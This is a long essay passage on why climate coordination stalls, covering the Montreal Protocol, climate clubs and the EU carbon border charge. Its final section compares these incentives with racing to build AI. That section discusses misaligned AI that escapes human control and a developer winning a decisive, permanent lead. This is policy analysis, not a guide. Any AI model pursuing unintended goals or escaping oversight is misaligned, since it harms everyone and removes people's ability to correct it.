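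André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over COP30, said in Antalya that no other government had followed by leaving the Paris Agreement or asking to leave the climate convention, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). He had reason to present the situation favorably, but membership is public record.

It is harder to say whether other countries have weakened their pledges. Outlook India's *The US Did Not Send An Official Delegation To COP* (2025) reports that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and argues that the American retreat reduces the pressure on everyone else. But the deadline fell only three weeks after Trump ordered the withdrawal, so most of those governments were already running late. In September 2025 China promised for the first time to reduce its total emissions, by 7–10% from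 their peak by 2035, which is a modest target but one that a country copying the United States would not have set.

A pledge can also become looser while appearing to become stricter. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, a paper from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, finds that India's 2035 pledge raises all three of its numerical targets but still relaxes the limit on its total emissions. If a country promises to cut CO2 per unit of output by 45% by 2030 and by 50% by 2035, and its economy grows by 6% a year between those dates, its permitted emissions rise by about 22%. India has set its emissions targets per unit of output since Copenhagen, so the American exit is unlikely to be the reason for the looser limit.

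The clearest losses are money and leadership. The United States has cut its climate aid, and no other power replaced it as a broker at Antalya. The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026) reports that James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean negotiators, said no party had enough influence to bring the two sides together. China attended but kept a low profile. About 90 countries, including Britain, Mexico and Nigeria, are expected at a separate conference next year on moving away from fossil fuels.

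The American government has also obstructed agreements among other countries. In October 2025, members of the UN's shipping agency were about to adopt a charge on emissions from ships. After the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A free rider would be glad to let others pay, so this obstruction is closer to a domestic conflict that the winners have extended abroad.

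So the exit is evidence against the fear that one large country's defection will make the rest give up. It does little to distinguish free riding from domestic conflict, since both can explain why other governments carried on much as before. The evidence is also early, because the withdrawal took effect only in January 2026 and governments may take longer to revise their policies.

### Where this leaves the four explanations

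General incapacity is the weakest explanation for these cases. The same Australians, under the same constitution, put a price on carbon and removed it two years later, so a fixed defect in people or states can't explain the reversal. Treaty design also explains little of what happened inside countries, because governments adopted policies before Kyoto, outside it and after others had left. It may still have mattered to the EU, which built its carbon market with its Kyoto target in mind.

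The free-riding and organised-losers theories both remain plausible, but they seem to explain different things. Domestic conflict better explains when a country acts and when it reverses course. Free riding better explains why even willing governments have usually done much less than the world needs, and why they spare industries that compete abroad. Gazmararian and Milner are right that the two theories are compatible. The two problems can even reinforce each other, as when American coal interests opposed Kyoto by pointing to China.

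Whether climate policy is blocked mainly by domestic interests or by fear of foreign competition matters most for what a government can do alone. In 2020 Germany passed a law to close its coal plants by 2038, with about €4 billion in compensation for the two largest lignite companies and up to €40 billion for the regions that depended on coal. It did not need Poland's or China's consent because the people it had to satisfy were Germans. Similar payments would not have stopped German steelmakers from worrying about competition from Chinese steel.

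## Why the ozone treaty succeeded with the same countries

In September 1987, ten years before Kyoto, more than sixty governments met in Montreal and agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Most of the damage came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Like a stable climate, it is a global public good. Ozone loss was also a stock problem, because some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more.

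Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of ozone-depleting substances. UN scientists estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

For years such an agreement looked unlikely. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned of the danger to the ozone layer in 1974. American shoppers cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments refused to follow. Britain was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers, and European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. At Montreal the United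 States asked for cuts of 95%, the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they settled on cuts of 50%.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol gave industrialised countries until 1998 to halve their use of CFCs. Developing countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years, and then had another ten years to halve it. They therefore had the same kind of duty as rich countries, only later, whereas Kyoto gave them no targets.

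From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later bans covered CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Kyoto's penalty, by contrast, applied only to members, so a country could escape it by leaving.

Members also created a fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs that developing countries faced in switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

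The original 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, but the treaty made it easy to go further. In London in 1990, members agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Unlike a climate COP, the ozone treaty's members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, and the decision binds every member. Members have always reached consensus on these changes, perhaps partly because an objector knows it could lose a vote.

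Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein's explanation for the different fates of the two treaties is that Montreal was an extraordinary bargain for the United States and Kyoto looked like a bad one. He compares estimates that officials and economists produced around the time of each decision:

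| Billions of dollars, United States only | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, made by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, if all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, made by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars, and Sunstein compiled them from a model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

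On these numbers, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent on CFC cuts even if no other country had made any. Sunstein concludes that the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it had no reason to defect. It still wanted a treaty, which would nearly triple the benefits.

The EPA's estimated benefits are so large partly because the agency counted cancers up to 2165 and gave distant ones considerable weight. Sunstein also adapts a Canadian study of global costs and benefits that stops in 2060. It puts the benefits at about $1,130 billion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of only 4.8 to 1. At that ratio, a country acting alone would need to receive about 21% of the world's benefits to break even on the average cut, which few if any countries could expect. The first cuts cost less than average, so some would have paid for themselves anyway. But if the Canadian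 figures are closer to the truth, most countries faced a prisoner's dilemma over fully protecting the ozone layer and solved it.

The Kyoto figures are also disputable, though only a large error would reverse them. If every country could have traded permits, the American cost would have fallen to $91 billion, still far more than the $12 billion benefit. Orszag and Dinan (2008), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, added that global trading would make cuts cheaper but be much less likely to change which countries benefit from them.

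Part of the problem was that Kyoto would have done little, reducing warming by only 0.03°C by 2100 according to Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate. The low American benefit is therefore evidence about one weak treaty rather than about climate treaties in general, and Sunstein thinks a better one would be in the world's interest.

National interest does not fully explain Montreal either. Ozone loss also put Britons at risk of skin cancer, yet their government resisted controls for years while the United States pressed for them. Sunstein attributes much of the difference to producers. American companies had already lost most of the spray-can market and were looking for substitutes, whereas CFC exports were important to Britain. British resistance therefore looks more like conflict over domestic losses than free riding.

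The US Senate also had not always insisted that developing countries act at the same time as rich ones. In 1988 it unanimously approved the ozone treaty, which gave developing countries ten extra years. The Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997 allowed them no such delay on climate. The senators had some reason to be stricter, because developing countries mattered more to future CO2 emissions than they had to CFCs.

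### How the trade ban changed the choice to join

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, counts ozone among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that trade sanctions can turn the decision to join a treaty into a different game, in which a country wants to join if enough others do.

Suppose ten countries trade goods containing CFCs, and trade between any two is worth 2 to each. Joining the treaty costs a country 6, net of its own gain from less ozone loss. Members and outsiders don't trade these goods with each other.

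| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 12 | 0 |

With the ban, a country does better to stay out of a small treaty and join a large one, and the turning point is six other members. Without the ban, its payoff would be 6 higher if it stayed out, whatever the others did. The ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. The Montreal Protocol also reduced the risk that too few countries would join at the start. It could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so it covered most of the market from the beginning.

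A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that treaty members will go through with one. Barrett thinks the threat was credible mainly because of leakage. If members had stopped making CFCs but kept buying them abroad, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, warned of this and wanted participation to be as broad as possible. When Russia looked likely to break the rules in the 1990s, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it too, and according to Barrett this threat worked.

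It is hard to know how much the ban added, because a threat that works is never carried out. China and India joined only after the fund existed, so money may have mattered to them at least as much as the ban. Barrett sees the two measures as complementary, because sanctions would be unfair to a country that had little to gain from protecting the ozone layer unless others paid its costs.

### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

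The obvious objection is that CFCs were a much smaller problem than fossil fuels. A few chemical companies made them, and people could give up spray cans without much hardship. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that a far wider range of activities causes climate change than caused ozone depletion, so the remedies have to be much broader and deeper.

The availability of substitutes for CFCs helps explain why the ozone treaty succeeded, but its role is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. In the 1970s, European companies warned that controls would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and a DuPont executive told senators that the science was purely speculative. Companies still had to develop the substitutes. American companies had a stronger incentive to do so because the government had already restricted CFCs, and DuPont supported an international freeze only in 1986,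 after making progress on alternatives. The substitutes then turned out cheaper than expected. Solar power similarly became cheap after governments had created a market for it.

Ozone was politically easier because the companies that stood to lose from a ban could also profit from it. DuPont could sell refrigerator makers a new chemical in place of the old one, and a worldwide ban on the old chemical would enlarge the market for the new one. A coal company has no comparable advantage in making solar panels.

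The ozone treaty contradicts the claim that countries are generally incapable of coordinating. The same states that stalled on climate protected the ozone layer, a global public good, from a slow, invisible danger, and democracies led the effort. A defender of the claim could reply that humanity coordinates only when the cost is low. But then coordination depends on incentives, so failure on climate does not predict failure on every other shared danger.

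Montreal cannot separate the other explanations of the climate stall, because ozone had better payoffs, a better-designed treaty and weaker opponents all at once.

### The Kigali Amendment

Governments later used the same treaty against global warming. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of CO2. In Kigali in 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFC use. Rich countries are to cut it by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, are to cut it by 80% by 2045, and India and some other hot countries by 85% by 2047.

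The same governments that had chosen voluntary pledges in Paris agreed to these binding schedules less than a year later. The fund pays for the switch in poorer countries, and a ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not joined the amendment begins in 2033. More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American chemical and air-conditioning companies that wanted to sell the replacements. Scientists estimate that the amendment could avoid up to about 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

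The Kigali Amendment shows that governments, including those of China and India, can make binding commitments on greenhouse gases. But HFCs account for only about 2% of greenhouse gas emissions, and they resemble CFCs in the ways that made CFCs easier to control. The amendment is good evidence that the ozone treaty's procedures work, but not that they could control emissions from coal.

### Nordhaus's climate club

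Applying a trade ban to CO2 would mean banning trade in nearly everything. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a milder penalty. Countries in a club would each adopt a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content.

He tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, each of which looks only to its own income. The example below shows the American choice when other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25:

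| Tariff on non-members | US gain if it joins | US gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price, in line with the small-coalition result. With one, participation depended on how much the club asked of its members:

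| Minimum carbon price | Emissions cut if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | All regions join with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gain with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even with a tariff of 10% |

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises with the price, while the harm from a 5% tariff on countries that refuse stays the same. In the model, this cost grows with the square of the carbon price, so it is about 16 times as high at $100 as at $25.

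Barrett had doubted that climate sanctions would be credible, since they hurt the countries that impose them. Nordhaus answers that small tariffs benefit a large importer because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. In his example, most of the American gain comes from taxing countries that have not yet joined, and that gain disappears once every other country has joined. Staying out would then cost the United States about $10 billion a year at a 2% tariff and save it $8.2 billion, a much narrower margin.

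Nordhaus also assumes that non-members do not retaliate and that governments amend trade law to forbid retaliation. That assumption looks weak after the United States threatened countries with tariffs for supporting a charge on shipping emissions. The burden would also be uneven. South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, joined in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, and the club often left it worse off, while Canada joined in 88%. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries. He also says the danger to open trade is serious enough to count against the whole idea.

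Iverson (2024) proposes a smaller club, in which only the United States and the EU set a high carbon price and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In his model, the club achieves about a third of the ideal emissions cut. But it needs American leadership, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is the closest thing to a climate club in force. It covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers became liable for the charge in January 2026, but according to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets, they do not have to hand over their first certificates until 30 September 2027. Nobody can yet say how much the charge reduces emissions.

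The charge also starts small, because European producers still receive many of their permits free and importers get a matching discount. Suppose, with invented figures, that European steelmakers get free permits for 97.5% of a benchmark of 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and a foreign mill emits 2.5 tonnes. For each tonne of steel, the importer owes for 2.5 − (0.975 × 1.5), or about 1.04 tonnes of CO2, which is €73 at €70 a tonne. When the free permits end in 2034, the charge on the same steel would be €175.

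Barrett thought it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded good. The EU's carbon border charge partly avoids this problem by starting with basic materials and using default values where producers lack good data. But foreign factories can escape the charge by turning steel into screws or furniture before exporting it. EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the scheme on 1 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Their negotiating positions had included extending it to about 180 to 200 kinds of finished and semi-finished goods, according to Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026).

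Another loophole is resource shuffling. A company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting any emissions. EU governments wanted importers of high-risk goods to prove that this had not happened. They also supported a power to suspend the charge on a product if its effect on prices did severe harm in Europe. This would protect European buyers, but it would also revive Barrett's credibility problem, because exporters would have reason to doubt that the EU will keep charging them when doing so harms Europeans.

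Nordhaus predicted that charges on carbon content would do little to make other countries act, because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity. CBAM still gives governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If exporters owe the EU €70 a tonne and their own government starts charging €20, their EU bill falls to €50. They pay the same in total, but €20 goes to their own government. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the countries whose carbon prices can be deducted. To qualify, a carbon price must apply to goods sold at home as well as to exports.

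Turkey may have responded to this incentive. It passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued binding carbon market rules in August 2026, according to the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026). Turkey also has a net-zero target for 2053, so the border charge is probably not the only reason. Norway and Iceland will apply the charge from January 2027, but they already belonged to the EU's carbon market.

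India has objected strongly to the charge. Johari (2026), in *Carbon Borders Without Differentiation*, argues that it conflicts with the principle that rich countries bear more responsibility. He also points out that checking emissions is especially burdensome for producers in developing countries, and that the EU will add up to 30% to its default values by 2028. India asked for an exemption during trade talks, and AlCircle's *Carbon border dispute deepens as EU refuses to reconsider India’s plea* reported that Brussels was preparing to refuse. Russia began a case at the World Trade Organization in 2025. In 2020, Colgan and colleagues had described the planned charge as an early sign of conflict between climate policy and open trade.

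The size of the burden is uncertain. Down To Earth's *EU carbon border tax comes into force raising costs for Indian exporters* quotes an estimate that the charge adds 25% to the price of the Indian steel and aluminium exports it affects. Sandbag's *The EU CBAM's real impact on India* (2026) accepts that India is heavily exposed but finds that the burden falls markedly once exporters adapt and European prices rise. An Indian mill would recover part of the charge if all steel sold in Europe became more expensive. Sandbag campaigns for carbon pricing, so it has some interest in finding that the burden is low.

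The EU's carbon border levy (CBAM) copies the ozone treaty's trade pressure but not its fund. The Montreal Protocol's richer members paid poorer countries to switch chemicals, whereas the money from CBAM certificates stays in Europe. Spending it on cleaner mills in India would answer much of the objection that the levy is unfair, but European governments would have to give up the revenue.

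## Whether AI risk has the same incentives as climate change

The ozone treaty suggests that coordination depends on incentives. If so, the climate record can help predict how governments will handle a new danger only if that danger creates similar incentives. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a free-rider problem in safety investment much like the one in climate policy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt.

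This debate is mainly about the danger of misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people can no longer control. AI could also do slower, more diffuse harm, for which the incentives are rather different.

### The two problems side by side

| Feature | Climate change | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | Billions of emitters under nearly 200 governments | A handful of leading developers and perhaps a dozen or two states |
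| Who bears the harm | Everyone, with only a small share falling on each emitter | Everyone, including the developer |
| Cost of restraint | Trillions of dollars for new energy systems, partly offset by savings on fuel | Little direct spending, but possibly a great loss of profit, power and useful technology |
| Delay before harm | Decades | Possibly years or less |
| Visibility of defection | Fairly good, because fuel use is hard to hide | Poor inside a laboratory, better for large data centres |
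| Reversibility | Very slow | None in the worst case |
| Agreement among experts | Strong | Weak on the size of the danger |
| What safety depends on | Total emissions | Partly the least careful capable developer |

Having few actors is not enough to secure agreement. China, the United States, India and the EU produce more than half of the world's fossil CO2, and they have still not agreed on how to share the cuts. The small number of actors is nevertheless the usual reason for optimism about AI, and *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a career climate advocate, suggests that it might make AI more tractable than climate change.

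Cost is harder to compare. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* calls the dollar cost of AI safety measures trivial next to the trillions needed to rebuild energy systems. That is plausible for testing and research, but less so for a pause, because a developer that stops gives up whatever the next system would have earned. *Notes from the other existential risk* makes this point by observing that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels did bring enormous benefits, but solar panels can supply the same electricity, while a more capable AI has no comparable substitute. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* also doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power has become cheaper than coal. That may be too pessimistic, since customers will pay more for a system that reliably does what they ask.

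Because the delay before harm is short, a company director or president who takes a risk with AI may live to suffer the consequences. Gardiner's point about leaving the damage to later generations therefore has less force. But climate scientists had decades to build a consensus, and engineers had decades to make clean energy cheap. AI researchers may have much less time, and nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

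Experts also disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, depending on the wording of the question. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to escape human control either, and in laboratory experiments, not knowing the threshold was enough to make cooperation collapse.

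### How developers' efforts combine

Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorted global public goods by how countries' efforts add up. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his scheme, which has five types:

- Aggregate effort: the result depends on everyone's total, as with limiting climate change.
- Weakest link: the result depends on whoever does least, as with eradicating a disease.
- Single best effort: one country can supply the good for all, as with deflecting an asteroid.
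- Mutual restraint: countries must refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons.
- Coordination: countries must do the same thing, such as measuring time in the same way.

The difference between the first two is easy to see in small countries. Monaco can ignore a climate treaty without much effect on the climate, but the world can eradicate polio only if every country takes part (Anomaly, 2009, *Book Review*).

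AI safety includes several of these types. AI Impacts treats the technical problem of making superintelligence safe as a single best effort, because one successful team could solve it for everybody. It treats the need for each country to refrain from seizing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) adds that shared safety standards need aggregate effort, and that there is a weakest-link problem because unsafe development in any country could endanger all of them.

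The classification affects what negotiators would have to argue about. In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint normally needs much more enforcement than a single best effort, but it needs no cost sharing. An agreement to hold back on AI might therefore avoid the disputes over money that have taken up much of the climate talks, though probably not all distributive conflict. Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may see AI safety rules as a brake on their growth, much as they saw emissions limits. They also warn that work on safety often makes AI more capable. A developer that found a way to make its systems safer might therefore keep it secret, in which case one team's success would not protect everyone.

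AI safety fits the weakest-link description to the extent that one capable developer is much more careless than the rest. Suppose ten countries emit equal amounts of CO2 and nine of them cut their emissions by 90%. Total emissions fall by 81%. Now suppose ten AI developers each run a separate 1% risk of causing a disaster, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If nine of them cut their own risk by 90%, the total falls by about 80%, to 1.9%, so safety in this case depends on aggregate effort, much as emissions do. If the tenth developer instead runs a 9% risk, the same effort by the other nine reduces the total only from 16.9% to 9.8%.

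Caution by other developers could even make the careless one more important. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how, if cautious developers slow down, the least cautious might end up with the most powerful systems. It adds that responsible developers may have more money and talent, which would counteract this.

### A game between two developers

In an example with invented numbers, two developers can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning 10, for an expected payoff of 5. A disaster takes 90 from each developer, whichever of them caused it, so each expected payoff falls by 90 times the probability of disaster.

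| Payoff to one developer | Risk 2% if one races, 4% if both | Risk 8% if one races, 10% if both | Risk 8% if one races, 20% if both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 | 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 | 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 |
| It holds back alone | 0 − 1.8 = −1.8 | 0 − 7.2 = −7.2 | 0 − 7.2 = −7.2 |
| Both race | 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 | 5 − 9 = −4 | 5 − 18 = −13 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is always best |

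At 2% and 4%, a developer does better by racing whether the other holds back (8.2 against 5) or races (1.4 against −1.8). At 8% and 10%, it does better by doing whatever the other does, so it should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 59% likely to hold back. At 8% and 20%, it does better by holding back even if the other races (−7.2 against −13).

In all three columns, a developer does better by racing only if its own racing adds less than about 5.6 percentage points of risk. Racing always adds 5 to its winnings, raising them either from 5 to 10 or from 0 to 5, but it also brings a loss of 90 times the added risk. In the stag hunt, racing alone adds 8 points of risk and joining a race already under way adds only 2, so a developer does better to race only if the other is racing.

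#### Why an emitter's choice is different

If each player instead bears only 2% of the loss, or 1.8 rather than 90, it is like the country in the earlier example that suffered 2% of the damage from its own emissions. A player still gains 5 by racing and would lose only 1.8 even if disaster were certain, so no level of danger would make it hold back. An emitter is in roughly this position, which is why better evidence about warming doesn't by itself change what a self-interested country does.

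An AI developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster. If the rest of the world lost 9,000, each developer's loss of 90 would be only about 1% of the total. But that loss is large compared with the prize, so self-interest can restrain a developer in a way that it does not restrain an emitter. The restraint may still come too late for everyone else. At risks of 2% and 4%, both developers still race, even though each one's racing adds an expected loss of 180 for outsiders.

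#### Believed risk and true risk

Developers in this game act on the risks they believe they face, so one optimistic developer is enough to turn a stag hunt into a race. Suppose the true risks are 8% and 10%, but one developer thinks they are 2% and 4%, and so it races. The other has the right figures but knows that its rival will race, so it races too, because −4 is better than −7.2.

Suppose the prize is 5 and the loss is 90. A researcher who thinks racing alone adds a 5% risk would put the expected loss at 4.5, which is less than the prize, while one who thinks it adds 10% would put it at 9, which is more. Estimates in the surveys differ by enough to change the incentive to race in this way. Evidence of the higher risk could therefore lead both developers to hold back without a treaty, if both trusted it.

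### What the race models add

The best-known formal model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older and more pessimistic. Each of n teams has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

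If capability varies between 0 and μ and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses

safety = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capabilities | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

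More teams and more hostility generally make the race more dangerous, which supports the idea that having few teams helps. But two bitter rivals can still cause a catastrophe. Surprisingly, information also adds to the danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners, while teams without any information have less reason to.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race or "pace", meaning advance no faster than safety does.

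Which of these the firms choose depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens if they race. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. The results fall into three ranges:

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
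| From there up to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms have less to gain by running ahead of it. The three ranges closely match the three columns of the worked game.

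In the middle range, a firm still cannot bring about restraint alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small, but the leader will not slow down unless it expects the rival to do the same.

Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm can respond to what the other does. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival notices, so cheating becomes more tempting. When risk is moderate, pacing survives only if the rival notices after a short delay. In the Armstrong model, teams choose once and nobody can retaliate, so knowing about a rival only makes a team more nervous. Real developers release new systems repeatedly and watch one another closely,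 which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, at least until one developer nears a decisive lead.

#### Whether a worse disaster deters racing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The cost of losing control matters most, and it may be much greater than the benefit of winning. When states see this cost as high enough, both pause out of self-interest. At lower costs they may be in a stag hunt or a straightforward race, and racing is most likely when they are nearly level. The leader may also pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

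The paper argues that perceived danger is rising and cites open letters and polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But presidents would be making the choice, and public concern is only loosely related to what they believe. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

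*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a nearly opposite result. If a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, the harm appears on both sides of each player's calculation and cancels out. Players then deploy an AI even when they expect doing so to leave them worse off, and a greater potential catastrophe does not stop them.

The worked game helps reconcile the two. If the risk of disaster is 8% whether one developer races or both do, the second racer adds no danger. A developer whose rival is racing then gets −7.2 by holding back and −2.2 by racing. If the loss from disaster is ten times larger, the payoffs become −72 and −67, so racing is still better by 5. Tan's result roughly corresponds to this case, because his players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. But if a second racer adds even 2 percentage points of risk,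 as in the stag hunt, the tenfold loss makes holding back better by 13. Mutual restraint was also stable in both cases for developers who had not yet begun to race.

So a lot depends on whether a second reckless project makes the world noticeably less safe. It probably does, since either project could go wrong and each pressures the other to cut corners. But a developer can still persuade itself that its rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

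Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and having winners share their gains. Sharing gains works well in the example. If the winner kept 6 and gave 4 to the loser, racing would gain a developer only 1 instead of 5, and holding back would be best even at 2% and 4%. It is less clear who would make a superpower share its gains if it won.

All of these models assume that racing makes the racers worse off as a group. That is not always true of the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players who always choose the safe option have an expected payoff of 59 each. If both always choose the unsafe option, each expects 68 times the probability of avoiding ruin, so both do better being unsafe unless the risk of ruin is above about 13%. Below that level, the players have no collective-action problem with each other, though they may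 have one with everyone else.

### The case that AI is harder

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) compares climate change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work. It argues that most global problems start as prisoner's dilemmas and turn into stag hunts as the damage builds up. Overfishing, for example, eventually makes fishing unprofitable for everyone, so fishing nations learn to cooperate. AGI would not follow this pattern, because a lead in AI grows instead of running out, there may be only one decisive round, and outsiders can't see what happens inside a laboratory.

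This is too optimistic about climate change. Thirty years of accumulating damage have not turned it into a stag hunt, and emissions growth has slowed largely because clean technology became cheap. The prediction that AI lacks such an escape is more convincing, for the reason already given about the price of safe AI.

The worry about repeated rounds is serious. If the developers played the 2%–4% game every year, one that cheated would gain 3.2 once and lose 3.6 in every later year that the other raced in response. Those losses would strongly deter cheating, but if a developer could win permanently by cheating in the first year, nobody would be left to punish it. The same essay points out that nuclear rivals could at least retaliate after a first strike, while a state that lost a race to superintelligence might not be able to.

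The prize may not last, because rivals could steal the leading model or copy its methods and catch up. The essay answers that leaders will race if they believe in the prize, even if it is not real. It also concedes that the game would move towards a stag hunt if racers came to believe that they would probably lose control of what they built.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma more directly, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and ignore how much one country's racing encourages others to race. If a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, treating the rival's choice as fixed will make racing look better than it is.

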